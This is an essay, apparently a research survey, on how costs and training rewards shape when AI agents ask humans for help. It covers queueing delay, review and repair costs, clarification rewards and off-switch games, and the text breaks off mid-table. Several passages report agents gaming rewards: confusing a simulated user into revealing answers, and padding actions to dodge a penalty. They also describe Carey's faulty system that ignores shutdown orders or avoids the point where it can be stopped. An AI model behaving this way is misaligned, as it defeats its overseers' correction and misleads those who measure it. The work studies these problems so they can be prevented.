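The cost of asking rises with the number of questions already waiting. A four-minute answer delays every question behind it by four minutes. If delay costs $0.50 a minute for each task, that answer adds $2 in delay costs when one question is behind it and $20 when ten are.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, argue that a fixed cost per human query suits crowdsourcing, where a company can pay for as many answers as it needs, but not a hospital department or fraud team with a fixed number of experts. In their model, software handles a case itself if the risk of error is below a threshold, and otherwise passes it to the experts. They prove that the best threshold rises with the backlog, so the software handles more cases when the experts are busy. The threshold falls when the software becomes less reliable. If cases arrive too fast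 and the software makes too many errors, no threshold can keep both the errors and the queue under control.

Checking and repairing an agent's work also takes up places in this queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that AI can reduce the average human time per task and still make tasks wait longer. With random arrivals and one hour of human attention available per hour, the average wait is

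(arrival rate × average of T²) / [2 × (1 − arrival rate × average of T)]

where T is the human time a task needs, including review and any later repair. The square gives long repairs a disproportionate effect.

Suppose 0.8 tasks arrive per hour, and one person takes exactly an hour to do each by hand. The average wait is 2 hours. With AI, each task needs half an hour of review, and one in twenty needs another eight hours of repair. The average human time per task falls from 60 to 54 minutes, so an objective that counts only human effort would score the change as an improvement, even though the average wait rises to 5.5 hours.

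Bartolucci and Vivo also find that reviewers should check less as the queue grows, because each check delays other tasks. More errors then get through. A designer who measures review time but not repairs would see the measured human time fall while later repair work builds up.

### Adding review and repair to the bill

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated how much review and repair reduce the time saved by AI. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, such as preparing reports, slides and spreadsheets, from 44 occupations. In one scenario, an expert has a model attempt the task, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

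M + R + (1 − s) · H

where M is the model's working time, R the expert's review time, H the time the expert needs to do the task, and s the share of the model's results that graders preferred to a human expert's.

On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5 worked for about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its results 39 per cent of the time. If the expert reviews each result and does the task themselves the other 61 per cent of the time, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. The table shows how many times faster each method is than an unaided expert. In the last column, the expert keeps asking the model to try again until a result is good enough.

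| Model | Share of results preferred | No review or repair | Try once, then redo | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

If the designer leaves out human time, GPT-4o looks the best of the four, but with review and repair included, using it takes longer than doing the work by hand. Trying a model once saves time only if s exceeds (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 28 per cent with GPT-5's working time.

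These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may succeed more often. But even if every result were good enough, 109 minutes of review would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times. So an agent can also save human time by making its work easier to check.

The calculation may overstate the amount of repair, because it counts a result as a failure unless graders preferred it to the expert's. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's failures most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. But the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Trying GPT-5 once saves about $54 per task, so one undetected mistake in every hundred tasks would cancel the saving if each one cost $5,400. The calculation also leaves out costs to people outside the system, such as a customer who has to deal with a mistake.

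Published estimates of savings often omit the cost of review. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that people charge an average of $24.79 per task, while agents using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39, a saving of 90 per cent, but it notes that people may still need to check the agents' work. If checking took the same share of human working time as in GDPval, it would add about $6.70 per task and reduce the saving to 63 per cent, before counting any repairs.

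For agents that write software, *ACEM* (2026) gives a formula that a designer could add to an objective. The human cost of a task is

hourly cost × (number of checks × hours per check + probability of repair × hours per repair)

At $90 an hour, two six-minute checks and a 0.3 probability of an hour's repair have an expected cost of $90 × (0.2 + 0.3) = $45. The model counts the computation for the agent's second attempt separately and leaves out the time people spend planning.

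### Dividing success by human effort

Robotics researchers have used a ratio instead of a sum. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied fleets of robots that call on a smaller group of remote supervisors. They define return on human effort as

(supervisors ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

Human time includes steering a robot remotely and resetting a stuck one, so the measure covers one form of repair. Waiting counts indirectly, because a stuck robot earns no reward.

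In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, one method for assigning supervisors achieved a return up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. It gave priority to stuck robots, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk of getting stuck. At first, however, it left stuck robots idle so that supervisors could give demonstrations instead. These improved the control program that all the robots shared, so helping one robot could reduce the help others needed later.

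The simulated supervisors were trained programs. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the method was only slightly ahead. Hoque and colleagues also assumed that all supervisors were equally skilled and could switch between robots instantly. *IIFL* (2023) keeps the same ratio but allows supervisors to differ in how they act.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, recommends measuring cost per success, including failed attempts and a share of training costs. It warns that leaving out human effort makes robots look more autonomous than they are.

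A ratio can also encourage under-asking. Suppose a fleet completes 10 tasks with one hour of help, or 50 tasks with ten hours, using the same number of robots and supervisors. Leaving those numbers out, the return is the number of completed tasks divided by one plus the hours of help, which gives 10 ÷ 2 = 5 in the first case and 50 ÷ 11 = 4.5 in the second. Maximising the ratio would leave 40 tasks undone to save nine hours. If an hour of help is worth one completed task, R − λU gives 9 and 40 instead, which favours more help. The ratio contains no λ, so it doesn't account for how much a completed task is worth relative to an hour of help. A designer can still use it to compare fleets that complete similar numbers of tasks, or maximise it subject to a minimum number of completed tasks.

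## Training an agent to act on the price

An agent with λ in its objective still has to learn when to ask, using the rewards from many attempts. A reward that looks sensible can teach it to ask about everything or nothing.

Most of the agents described below learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score of

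(reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training favours the choices an agent makes in attempts that score above average. A charge for questions therefore has an effect only if the agent asks more questions in some attempts at a task than in others. If it asks one question at the same price in every attempt, the charge lowers every reward equally and doesn't change which attempts score above average.

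### A flat charge for each interaction

Yao and colleagues tested their flat charge on games in which an agent has up to 15 turns to work out something hidden, such as the twist in a story. Each turn, the agent can gather information or submit an answer for the user to check. Only submissions count as involving the user, so their finding that a flat charge can harm performance applies to requests for confirmation, not to questions.

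They blame the harm mainly on the sparse reward. The agent can learn from a lower total that it involved the user too often, but not which submission was premature or what it should have done instead. Early in training, when most submissions are wrong, the agent may raise its reward fastest by submitting less, and it then loses feedback it could have learned from.

Their remedy, Behavioral Agentic Optimization, sets the flat charge to zero and works in two stages:

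1. The agent first learns from example games written by GPT-4o. In these, the player keeps a list of hypotheses, revises it when the evidence contradicts it, plans around the remaining turns and avoids repeating questions.
2. The agent then practises with reinforcement learning. It loses a fixed amount whenever it involves the user twice in a row, and a further amount if it fails after using up its computation on long reasoning instead of taking its turns.

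The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3-4B. Each cell gives the score, then the share of the agent's actions that involved the user. UserRL is an earlier training method.

| Training | Function-Gym | Telepathy-Gym | Turtle-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 0.69, 21% | 0.66, 19% | 0.11, 29% |
| Without the penalties | 0.72, 38% | 0.56, 53% | 0.08, 87% |
| Without the example games | 0.47, 25% | 0.56, 15% | 0.11, 34% |
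| UserRL | 0.53, 38% | 0.66, 43% | 0.06, 76% |

Without the penalties, the agent consulted the user about two to three times as often, and its score improved in only one game. With the penalties but no example games, its score in Function-Gym was much lower. However, the comparison does not include an agent with both the example games and a flat charge, so a flat charge may have produced some of the improvement.

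The penalty for consecutive interactions is also easy to avoid. An agent that submits three answers in a row is penalized twice, but it can avoid both penalties by running pointless searches between submissions, even though the user still checks three answers. Yao and colleagues want to discourage submissions made without new information, but their formula depends only on whether the previous action involved the user.

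They also found that some agents in Turtle-Gym exploited the simulated user by writing long answers that confused it into giving away the solution or rewarding a wrong answer. When a stronger model played the user in testing, the UserRL agent earned only 15 per cent of its training reward, while the agent with both stages of training earned 58 per cent.

### Charges that depend on effort

Sun and colleagues divide questions into three classes so that the charge depends on effort. Their simulated user has a full description of the task, while the agent sees a vague version. For the software tasks, the full description averages 194 words and the vague one averages 11.

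| Effort | What the agent asks for | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Something in the full description | +0.05 once, if all questions are low-effort |
| Medium | Something outside the description, which the user considers and then can't answer | −0.1 per question |
| High | Something the user would have to look up or work out, for example by reading code | −0.5 per question |

The reward for the task and a reward for following the user's preferences are added to these amounts.

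It is unclear whether an agent that asks no questions earns the 0.05 bonus. Taken literally, the rule gives it the bonus, because it asked nothing that took more than low effort. But Sun and colleagues describe the bonus as encouragement for necessary questions, which makes sense only if silent agents don't get it. In a preliminary experiment, adding the bonus raised the number of questions from 0.81 to 1.10 per session, which also fits the reading that silent agents get no bonus.

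On that reading, the first question can pay for itself even if its answer is useless. If p is the probability that the question is low-effort and the alternative is medium effort, the expected reward from asking is

0.05p − 0.1(1 − p)

This is positive if p is above two-thirds. If the alternative is high effort, p must be above 91 per cent. After one low-effort question, further ones add no penalty, even if the agent asks ten when two would be enough.

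The training formula given by Sun and colleagues also weakens the penalty, because it limits each attempt's reward to the range from 0 to 1 before subtracting the group average. A failed attempt with five high-effort questions then counts the same as a failed attempt with none. A perfect attempt gains nothing from the bonus, because its reward is already 1.

Even so, the charges had a large effect in the preliminary experiment:

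| Reward for questions | Questions per session | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed 96 per cent of the poor questions but also 70 per cent of the good ones, and the bonus restored only a few of those. The share of questions that were good still rose, so a designer who tracks only that share would miss the loss. It is unclear from the experiment how many of the lost good questions the agent needed.

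In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps with GPT-5-Nano as the user. The table compares the full reward with a version that leaves out the charges and bonus for effort.

| | Untrained | Full reward | Without effort terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: task score | 38.6 | 56.3 | 53.4 |
| Software: low-effort sessions | 43.7% | 75.6% | 37.8% |
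| Web research: task score | 18.2 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| Web research: low-effort sessions | 37.6% | 47.7% | 44.8% |

The agent with the full reward did better at the tasks and required less effort. Sun and colleagues say this is because agents without the effort terms ask many poor questions instead of addressing what is blocking their progress. But the agent rewarded for task success alone did slightly better on the software task, scoring 56.8. The evidence that penalizing effort improves task performance is therefore weak.

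The agent learned when to ask. On the software task, it asked in all sessions with vague instructions, up from half before training, but still rarely asked when the instructions were precise. Medium-effort questions first increased and then declined, as if the agent had learned to ask more often before learning which questions were useful. Without the effort terms, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing.

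Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on 100 software tasks. The trained agent asked questions in 98 per cent of sessions, compared with 35 per cent for the other agents, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79 per cent of its sessions. They gave it an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. However, it asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, although its training had penalised those most heavily. A simulated user's effort rating depends on whether the answer is in a description, but a person may find the same question much harder. Some participants also complained that the agent kept asking for details they couldn't provide.

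### Paying for useful questions

A designer who thinks an agent asks too few questions can reward it for good ones. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), each task lacks three to five pieces of information, called blockers, that the agent can get only by asking. A language model plays the human. It gives the missing information if a question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

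To train an agent, Elfeki and colleagues use the reward

0.3 × (relevant questions) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (blockers resolved ÷ all blockers)

The first two terms encourage question precision, the share of questions that target information the agent lacks. The last term is blocker recall. No term rewards completing the task.

If a question has probability p of being relevant, the first two terms give it an expected reward of

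0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1

This is positive if p is above 25 per cent. The coverage term lowers this threshold by adding 0.33 for resolving one of three blockers, or 0.2 for resolving one of five. A question is then worth asking if its chance of resolving a new blocker is above 14 per cent in a task with three blockers, or 17 per cent in a task with five.

This reward therefore encourages asking. It sets the price of the person's effort in answering a relevant question at −0.3, so the agent gains from using that effort. In a task with five blockers, an agent that asks 20 questions and resolves all five receives 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 1, even though the person has to read 15 irrelevant questions. A silent agent receives 0. The penalty for irrelevant questions discourages more extreme behaviour, since asking 50 questions and resolving four of the five blockers would earn 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6.

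The subsidy suits these tasks because completing them requires resolving every blocker. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B separately on database queries and software engineering, with 120 training tasks and 30 new test tasks for each. Question precision, blocker recall and the share of completed tasks all rose. Training on only one kind of task also improved performance on the other, which suggests that the agent learned something general about noticing gaps.

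Every training task had at least three gaps, so the agent never practised on a task that needed no questions. It might therefore ask unnecessary questions in ordinary work, where many instructions are complete. A designer could reduce this risk by adding tasks with complete instructions to the training set, on which every question would lose the agent 0.1. To turn the subsidy into a price, the designer would also have to reward task completion and penalize relevant questions, so that the agent gains from asking only by using the answer.

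### Credit for what an answer adds

A reward for completing the task has its own weakness, because it gives every step in a successful attempt the same credit. If an agent asks two questions and only the second helps, training encourages both. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, try to give each question the credit it deserves. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of a language model to estimate how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply. The information gain of a question is

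log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

Suppose an agent asks which year a user means. The frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2 without the user's reply and 0.8 with it, so the gain is log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3, so the agent earns 0.42 for this question.

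This measures something close to the value of an answer, but in units of information. A reply that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.04 also earns 0.42, although it improves the agent's chance of being right by only 3 percentage points rather than 60. Li and colleagues also subtract the average credit within each group of attempts, so a helpful question can get negative credit if the agent asked better ones in other attempts. The agent learns which questions are better than others, but not whether any of them was worth the user's time.

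A second term deals with whether to ask at all. It depends on a label in the training data that marks each query as ambiguous or clear:

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear query | −0.30 | 0 |

Asking about an ambiguous query thus scores 0.60 higher than not asking, while asking about a clear one scores 0.30 lower. The agent therefore gains on average from asking when the chance that the query is ambiguous is greater than one in three. The term applies once per conversation, so a second or third question adds no further penalty.

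Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with GPT-4o as the user. They tested it on 1,952 questions from PACIFIC, the financial question set that Berant and colleagues also used, and measured accuracy by the same kind of word overlap.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Accuracy after asking | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
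| With information gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | **0.795** | **0.768** | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity bonus made the agent ask much more often, and the information gain improved the results of asking. But the agent trained with both also asked a question on roughly a quarter of the clear queries. Only 16 per cent of the queries in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so about 60 per cent of the conversations in which it asked a question did not need one.

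With both the information gain and the ambiguity bonus, the agent asks questions in about 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 6 per cent with the information gain alone, and its accuracy is 0.059 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Users therefore gain about 0.2 points of accuracy (0.059 ÷ 0.30) for each additional conversation in which the agent asks questions. Anyone who would give up more accuracy than that to avoid being asked is better off without the ambiguity bonus.

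Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. When Li and colleagues reduced the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1, accuracy fell to 0.702, lower than with no bonus. When they raised it to 0.5, accuracy was 0.703. The right amount for other agents may not be 0.3.

The same reward can also lead to different behaviour in different models. Google's Gemma 2 9B, trained in the same way, asked for clarification on 81 per cent of ambiguous queries but only 3 per cent of clear ones. A designer who changes the underlying model should therefore measure again how often it asks.

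The choice of simulated user matters just as much. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the user, the agent asked about only 46 per cent of ambiguous queries, and its accuracy fell to 0.677. Li and colleagues checked eight of the small model's replies by hand, and only one matched what the user was supposed to want. A 7-billion-parameter model got all eight right, and the agent trained with it did almost as well as the one trained with GPT-4o. An agent that gets bad answers in training learns that answers are worth little, and may then ask real people too rarely.

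The frozen copy keeps the measure of information gain fixed while the agent trains. When Li and colleagues let the agent's current version compute the gain instead, every update to the agent also changed how its questions were scored. Accuracy dropped to 0.607, and the agent asked about only 23 per cent of ambiguous queries.

### When a request pays as much as a correct answer

Too large a reward for asking can make an agent ask for help instead of doing the task. In *ProactiveBench*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images that are sometimes unreadable, for example because something blocks the view. The model can name the object, decline to answer or request help, such as by asking the user to move the obstacle. It receives a reward of 1 for naming the correct object, a fixed reward h for a suitable request and 0 for anything else.

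With this reward, the model should name the object only if its chance of being right is above h. At h = 0.5, it should request help whenever it is less than 50 per cent sure. At h = 1, naming the object is never better than requesting help, even if the model is certain.

The reward h can be converted into a price. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, recognises about 81 per cent of objects when given a clear image, so help is worth at most about 0.81. If h equals that value minus the price, a reward of 0.5 implies a price of 0.31 per request, and 0.75 implies 0.06. A reward of 1 implies a price of −0.19, which is again a subsidy.

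| Reward for a request | Accuracy | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 37.4% | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 38.6% | 1.2 |
| 1 | – | 15.1 |

De Min and colleagues report that at h = 1 the model made too many requests and rarely named an object. In a test with video frames, it made 18.6 requests per task and was right 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 requests and 55.6 per cent at h = 0.75.

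The model learned from single choices rather than whole conversations. It received its reward as soon as it requested help, without having to use that help, so nothing in training discouraged repeated requests. If the reward had come only from the final answer, minus a penalty for each request, endless requests would have earned a negative reward.

Another model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, did not fail in this way. At h = 1 it made 3.7 requests per task and reached 40.7 per cent accuracy, up from 4.5 per cent before training. It had declined to answer very often before training, and may have kept more of a tendency to name objects than the reward warranted. Because an agent can behave well under a badly set reward, a good test result does not prove that the reward is right.

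### Why training can end in always or never asking

An agent whose first few questions are bad may stop asking before it learns to ask good ones. No published result proves this, but in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove something similar for abstention, where a model declines to answer.

Their model earns 1 for a correct answer, loses a penalty for a wrong one and gets 0 if it abstains. With a penalty of 4.5, it should answer only if its chance of being right is above 4.5 ÷ 5.5 = 82 per cent. But training can teach it to abstain on everything. Let p be the probability that the model answers. In the simplest case, each training step changes the model's tendency to answer, v, in proportion to

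p(1 − p) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m is the expected score from answering. The second term in the brackets is an anchor, a common addition to training that pulls the model back towards its original tendency v₀ with strength β.

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As the model answers less often, both the incentive to answer the right questions and the anchor meant to prevent this drift weaken.

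The collapse has three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- The model abstains during training, rather than through a rule that someone applies afterwards.
- Its tendency to answer is partly shared between questions, so that losses on hard questions also make it less willing to answer easy ones.

In the cases Che and colleagues analyse, removing any of these conditions prevents the collapse. For example, if the model had a separate tendency for each question, it would learn approximately the right threshold.

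The collapse is easy to miss because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering. Within ten training steps, the language models tested had stopped answering questions they could still solve.

For requests, asking corresponds to answering, and carrying on without asking corresponds to abstaining. Suppose a developer's answer is worth 0.25 in half of an agent's tasks and 0.02 in the other half, and the price of a request is 0.2. Asking gains 0.05 in the first half and loses 0.18 in the second, for an average loss of 0.065. The agent should ask only in the first half, but if it can't yet tell the two kinds of task apart, training makes it ask less often in both. Once it asks in only 1 per cent of attempts, a group of eight attempts has only an 8 per cent chance of containing any question to learn from.

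The analogy has limits. Che and colleagues' proof covers a simplified model of how a language model decides, and they leave open whether it extends to ordinary language models that use the same parameters for deciding and answering. The consequences of asking a question also depend on how the agent uses the reply, and abstention has no direct counterpart to that step.

The factor p(1 − p) is just as small when an agent asks almost every time. An agent that earns more by asking on average, as under the HIL-BENCH reward, could end up asking in nearly every task and rarely learn how well it would have done alone. Che and colleagues do not study this case, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's excessive requests are not an example of it, because its reward favoured requests in every situation.

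Li and colleagues' experiments show how hard it can be to train an agent to ask questions when it rarely asks any at the start. Their agent never asked anything after its initial training on example conversations, and with only the accuracy reward it still asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous queries, even though there was no charge for questions. The 0.30 penalty for staying silent on an ambiguous query can't help by itself either, because it cancels out when every attempt in a group is silent and loses the same amount. The agent can learn that asking is better only if some attempts ask.

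### How training can erase the price

GRPO's scoring creates a further problem when answers are rare. A group then contains at most one attempt with an answer, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of that attempt's gain or loss. In a group of eight, the attempt scores +2.65 if the answer is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the designer set the penalty at 1 or 4.5. Che and colleagues show that the model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure, instead of the 82 per cent intended with a penalty of 4.5.

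The same arithmetic applies to a price on requests. Suppose a task is impossible without an answer from the developer, and only one of eight attempts asks. The seven that don't ask earn 0. The one that asks earns 1 − λ if it succeeds and −λ if it fails, so for any λ between 0 and 1 its score is +2.65 for success and −2.65 for failure. The agent should ask if its chance of success with the answer is above λ, but it learns to ask only if that chance is above one half. At a price of 0.1, it would learn not to ask when the answer gives it a 30 per cent chance of success, although asking would gain 0.2 on average.

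A designer can keep the size of the price by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, but this does not prevent the collapse. To prevent it, Che and colleagues recommend taking the decision whether to answer out of training. Their model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a scoring rule rewards accurate confidence. At the time of use, a threshold on the reported confidence determines whether to show the answer. The model keeps learning because it can't avoid a bad score by not answering. In their experiments on language models, this method raised the share of questions answered, the accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates.

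For requests, the agent could report two probabilities of success in every training task, one if it continues alone and one if it first gets an answer. When the agent is in use, a separate rule would compare the difference with λ, so the designer could change the price without retraining the agent. The first probability would not be enough by itself, since Min and colleagues found that difficulty is a poor guide to when help is useful. To learn the second, the agent would need training attempts in which it receives answers at random, including in tasks where it would not have asked.

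### Charging by instruction

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and write instructions for when the agent should ask a question. This takes far fewer resources than training, but the instructions rarely give a price for interrupting the person, so the model has to set one itself.

In Li and colleagues' tests, one prompt let an untrained Qwen2.5-7B choose between reasoning, asking and answering. The model asked questions more often when the query was clear (41 per cent) than when it was ambiguous (33 per cent). When another prompt told it to ask first every time, its accuracy was 0.177, compared with 0.312 when it answered immediately. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

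De Min and colleagues gave models hints about what a request could achieve, such as that moving an object might reveal what is behind it, but not about when to stop making requests. Across 22 models, the hints added an average of 1.9 requests per task and raised accuracy by about 8 points to 25.8 per cent. In 16 per cent of cases, however, models kept making requests until they reached the limit.

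Training can attach a price to an instruction. Sun and colleagues gave their simulated users different wishes about questions, and the agent lost reward when it ignored them:

| What the user wants | Charge |
|---|---|
| No questions | 1 if the agent asks any |
| Questions only at the beginning | 1 if the agent asks later |
| One question at a time | 0.5 for each message that breaks the rule |
| An attempt to solve the problem before asking | 0.1 for each question that shows no such attempt |
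| At least three questions | 1 for each question short of three |

A user who wants no questions sets a price as high as the value of the whole task, while a user who wants at least three rewards the agent for asking them. The agent learns to read the price from an ordinary sentence, whereas Berant and colleagues' method gives it as a number.

After this training, the agent followed users' wishes in 89 per cent of the software sessions in which it asked something, up from 69 per cent. When it was trained without the reward for following them, the figure fell to 47 per cent. GPT-5, without this training, followed them in 13 per cent. Some of the wishes were deliberately odd, such as questions in five languages at once, so the figures probably understate how well GPT-5 would follow more usual requests. The trained agent also became better at following eight kinds of wishes not included in its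 training. When Sun and colleagues left out the reward for following wishes, the agent at first improved on these new kinds too, but began to ignore them after about 100 training steps.

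## Finding and preventing under-asking

Sun and colleagues penalized their agent for asking effortful questions, which led it to drop most of its good questions, including some that may have been worth the effort of answering. A lower penalty might prevent this, but some agents under-ask for unrelated reasons.

### Three causes

In the checkout example, with success scored at 1 and failure at 0, the developer's answer is worth 0.25 because it raises the coding agent's probability of success from 0.7 to 0.95. Suppose a wrong guess also overcharges customers, so failure should score −2. The expected value is then 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 for guessing and 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 for asking, so the answer is worth 0.75. If the reward leaves out this harm, the agent still values the answer at 0.25, so it guesses when it should ask if the price of asking is between 0.25 and 0.75.

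An overconfident agent may not ask even if the reward includes the harm. If it thinks its guess is 95 per cent safe, it expects no improvement from the developer's answer and won't ask at any positive price. Including the harm doesn't change this, because the agent then expects a reward of 0.85 whether it asks or not. Including the harm would help if the agent were only mildly overconfident. An agent that puts its chance of success at 0.9 values the answer at 0.05 without the harm and at 0.15 with it.

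A price above the real cost of the person's time makes even a well-calibrated agent ask too little. If the developer's effort to answer a question costs 0.1 but the designer sets the price λ at 0.3, the agent skips a question worth 0.25.

| Cause | Value the agent computes | True value | Price | Real cost of the effort | Loss per task from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward omits the harm | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
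| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Price too high | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

If the designer lowers the price almost to zero, the agent with the incomplete reward and the agent with the inflated price both start asking, but the overconfident agent still guesses.

### The off-switch game

A simple game shows how a price changes an agent's reasons for consulting a person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) builds on a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, an AI assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow the action or switch the assistant off. The assistant and the person share one payoff, which is 0 if the action doesn't happen. Only the person knows what the action is worth.

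If the assistant waits, a rational person allows only the good actions. Suppose the action is to publish the code with the guessed discount rule, which is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Publishing without waiting has an expected value of 0.1, and switching off is worth 0. Because the person blocks the harmful version, waiting is worth 0.7, which is 0.6 more than the best alternative. In general, the gain from waiting is the smaller of the action's expected benefit (here 0.7) and its expected harm (here 0.3 × 2 = 0.6). The assistant therefore always gains by waiting when it is unsure whether the action is good, and neither gains nor loses when it is certain.

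As Garber and colleagues point out, this result requires the person's answer to be free. If an answer has a price λ, the assistant waits only when the gain from waiting exceeds λ. At λ = 0.15, it still waits in the example above. But if its guess had a 0.95 chance of being right, the expected harm from publishing would be only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so it would publish without waiting.

Penalties for asking also add up over a long task. People judge small steps more reliably than long plans, so the most cautious assistant asks before every step. With a penalty of 0.02 per question, asking before every step of a 50-step task would cancel a reward of 1. The assistant would score higher by skipping most of the checks and accepting some risk.

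The person may want the assistant to ask less often. An assistant that asked before every file edit would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would take so much attention that few people would use it. If it skips routine checks, it can still obey an instruction to stop, but the person has fewer chances to give one before something goes wrong.

Human mistakes also reduce the gain from waiting. If the developer misjudges one version in ten, good or bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.57, and the gain falls from 0.6 to 0.47, so the assistant stops asking at a lower price on the developer's time.

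Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can also be right to act without asking when the person lacks information, even if asking carries no penalty. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant's code works on only one of them. The person knows which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version its code works on. Working code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0, which is a loss of 5. Code for 1.0 fails on a computer running 2.0 without crashing it, which is a loss of 1. All four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely.

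If the assistant always waits, and the person can't see the code, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the older code immediately and waits only with the newer code, the average is 1.75. If the request stated which version the code was for, always asking would do best, with an average of 2. A designer who wants an agent to ask more often therefore has to make sure its requests contain what the person needs to decide. Reading this extra information takes effort, which the price should include.

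### When the agent is wrong about what matters

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines an AI system whose reward formula may contain a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) In the paper's example, an action is worth 2 or −50 to the person with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the system compute 54 instead of −50. It then rates the action above the safe alternative, whatever the person tells it.

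The system ignores the person even when they tell it to shut down. The error and the harmful version of the action occur together 5 per cent of the time, and the person then loses 50, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. They can gain at most 2 in any other case, so they would be better off without the system. If the programmers make the system obey every shutdown instruction without calculating whether to obey, the person can gain 0.9 on average.

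A lower price would not help here, since the faulty system assigns no value to the person's reply. A fixed rule does help, but Carey shows that it can also fail. If the faulty system can reach the same outcome while avoiding the point where the person can shut it down, it does so. Similarly, a coding agent that must ask before deleting a database table might empty the table instead. Rules about when an agent must ask should therefore cover outcomes, such as data loss, as well as particular commands.

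One reply to Carey is that a programming error can defeat any method, including a fixed shutdown rule. He answers that engineers can check one small piece of code more easily than a complete model of what people want.

These games have only a few possible actions, and the assistant calculates the best one exactly. Most language-model agents don't do this. Carey also chose the 10 per cent error rate and the loss of 50 for illustration. A designer can use the games to learn which assumptions make an agent defer to a person, but needs tests to measure how often real agents under-ask.

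### Under-asking without a price

HiL-Bench, the benchmark of Elfeki and colleagues, provides some of the clearest evidence that agents can under-ask even when questions are free. Its 300 tasks, split evenly between software engineering and writing database queries, contain 1,131 information gaps. In 42 per cent of the gaps, a necessary detail is missing. For example, an agent might have to count "quick" pit stops without being told how short a quick stop is. Another 36 per cent are ambiguous requests, and 22 per cent are contradictions. Elfeki and colleagues told the agents that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask when they couldn't resolve something themselves.

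The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to decide whether to ask. The last two columns give each model's blocker recall and question precision.

| Model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | | | | |
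| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
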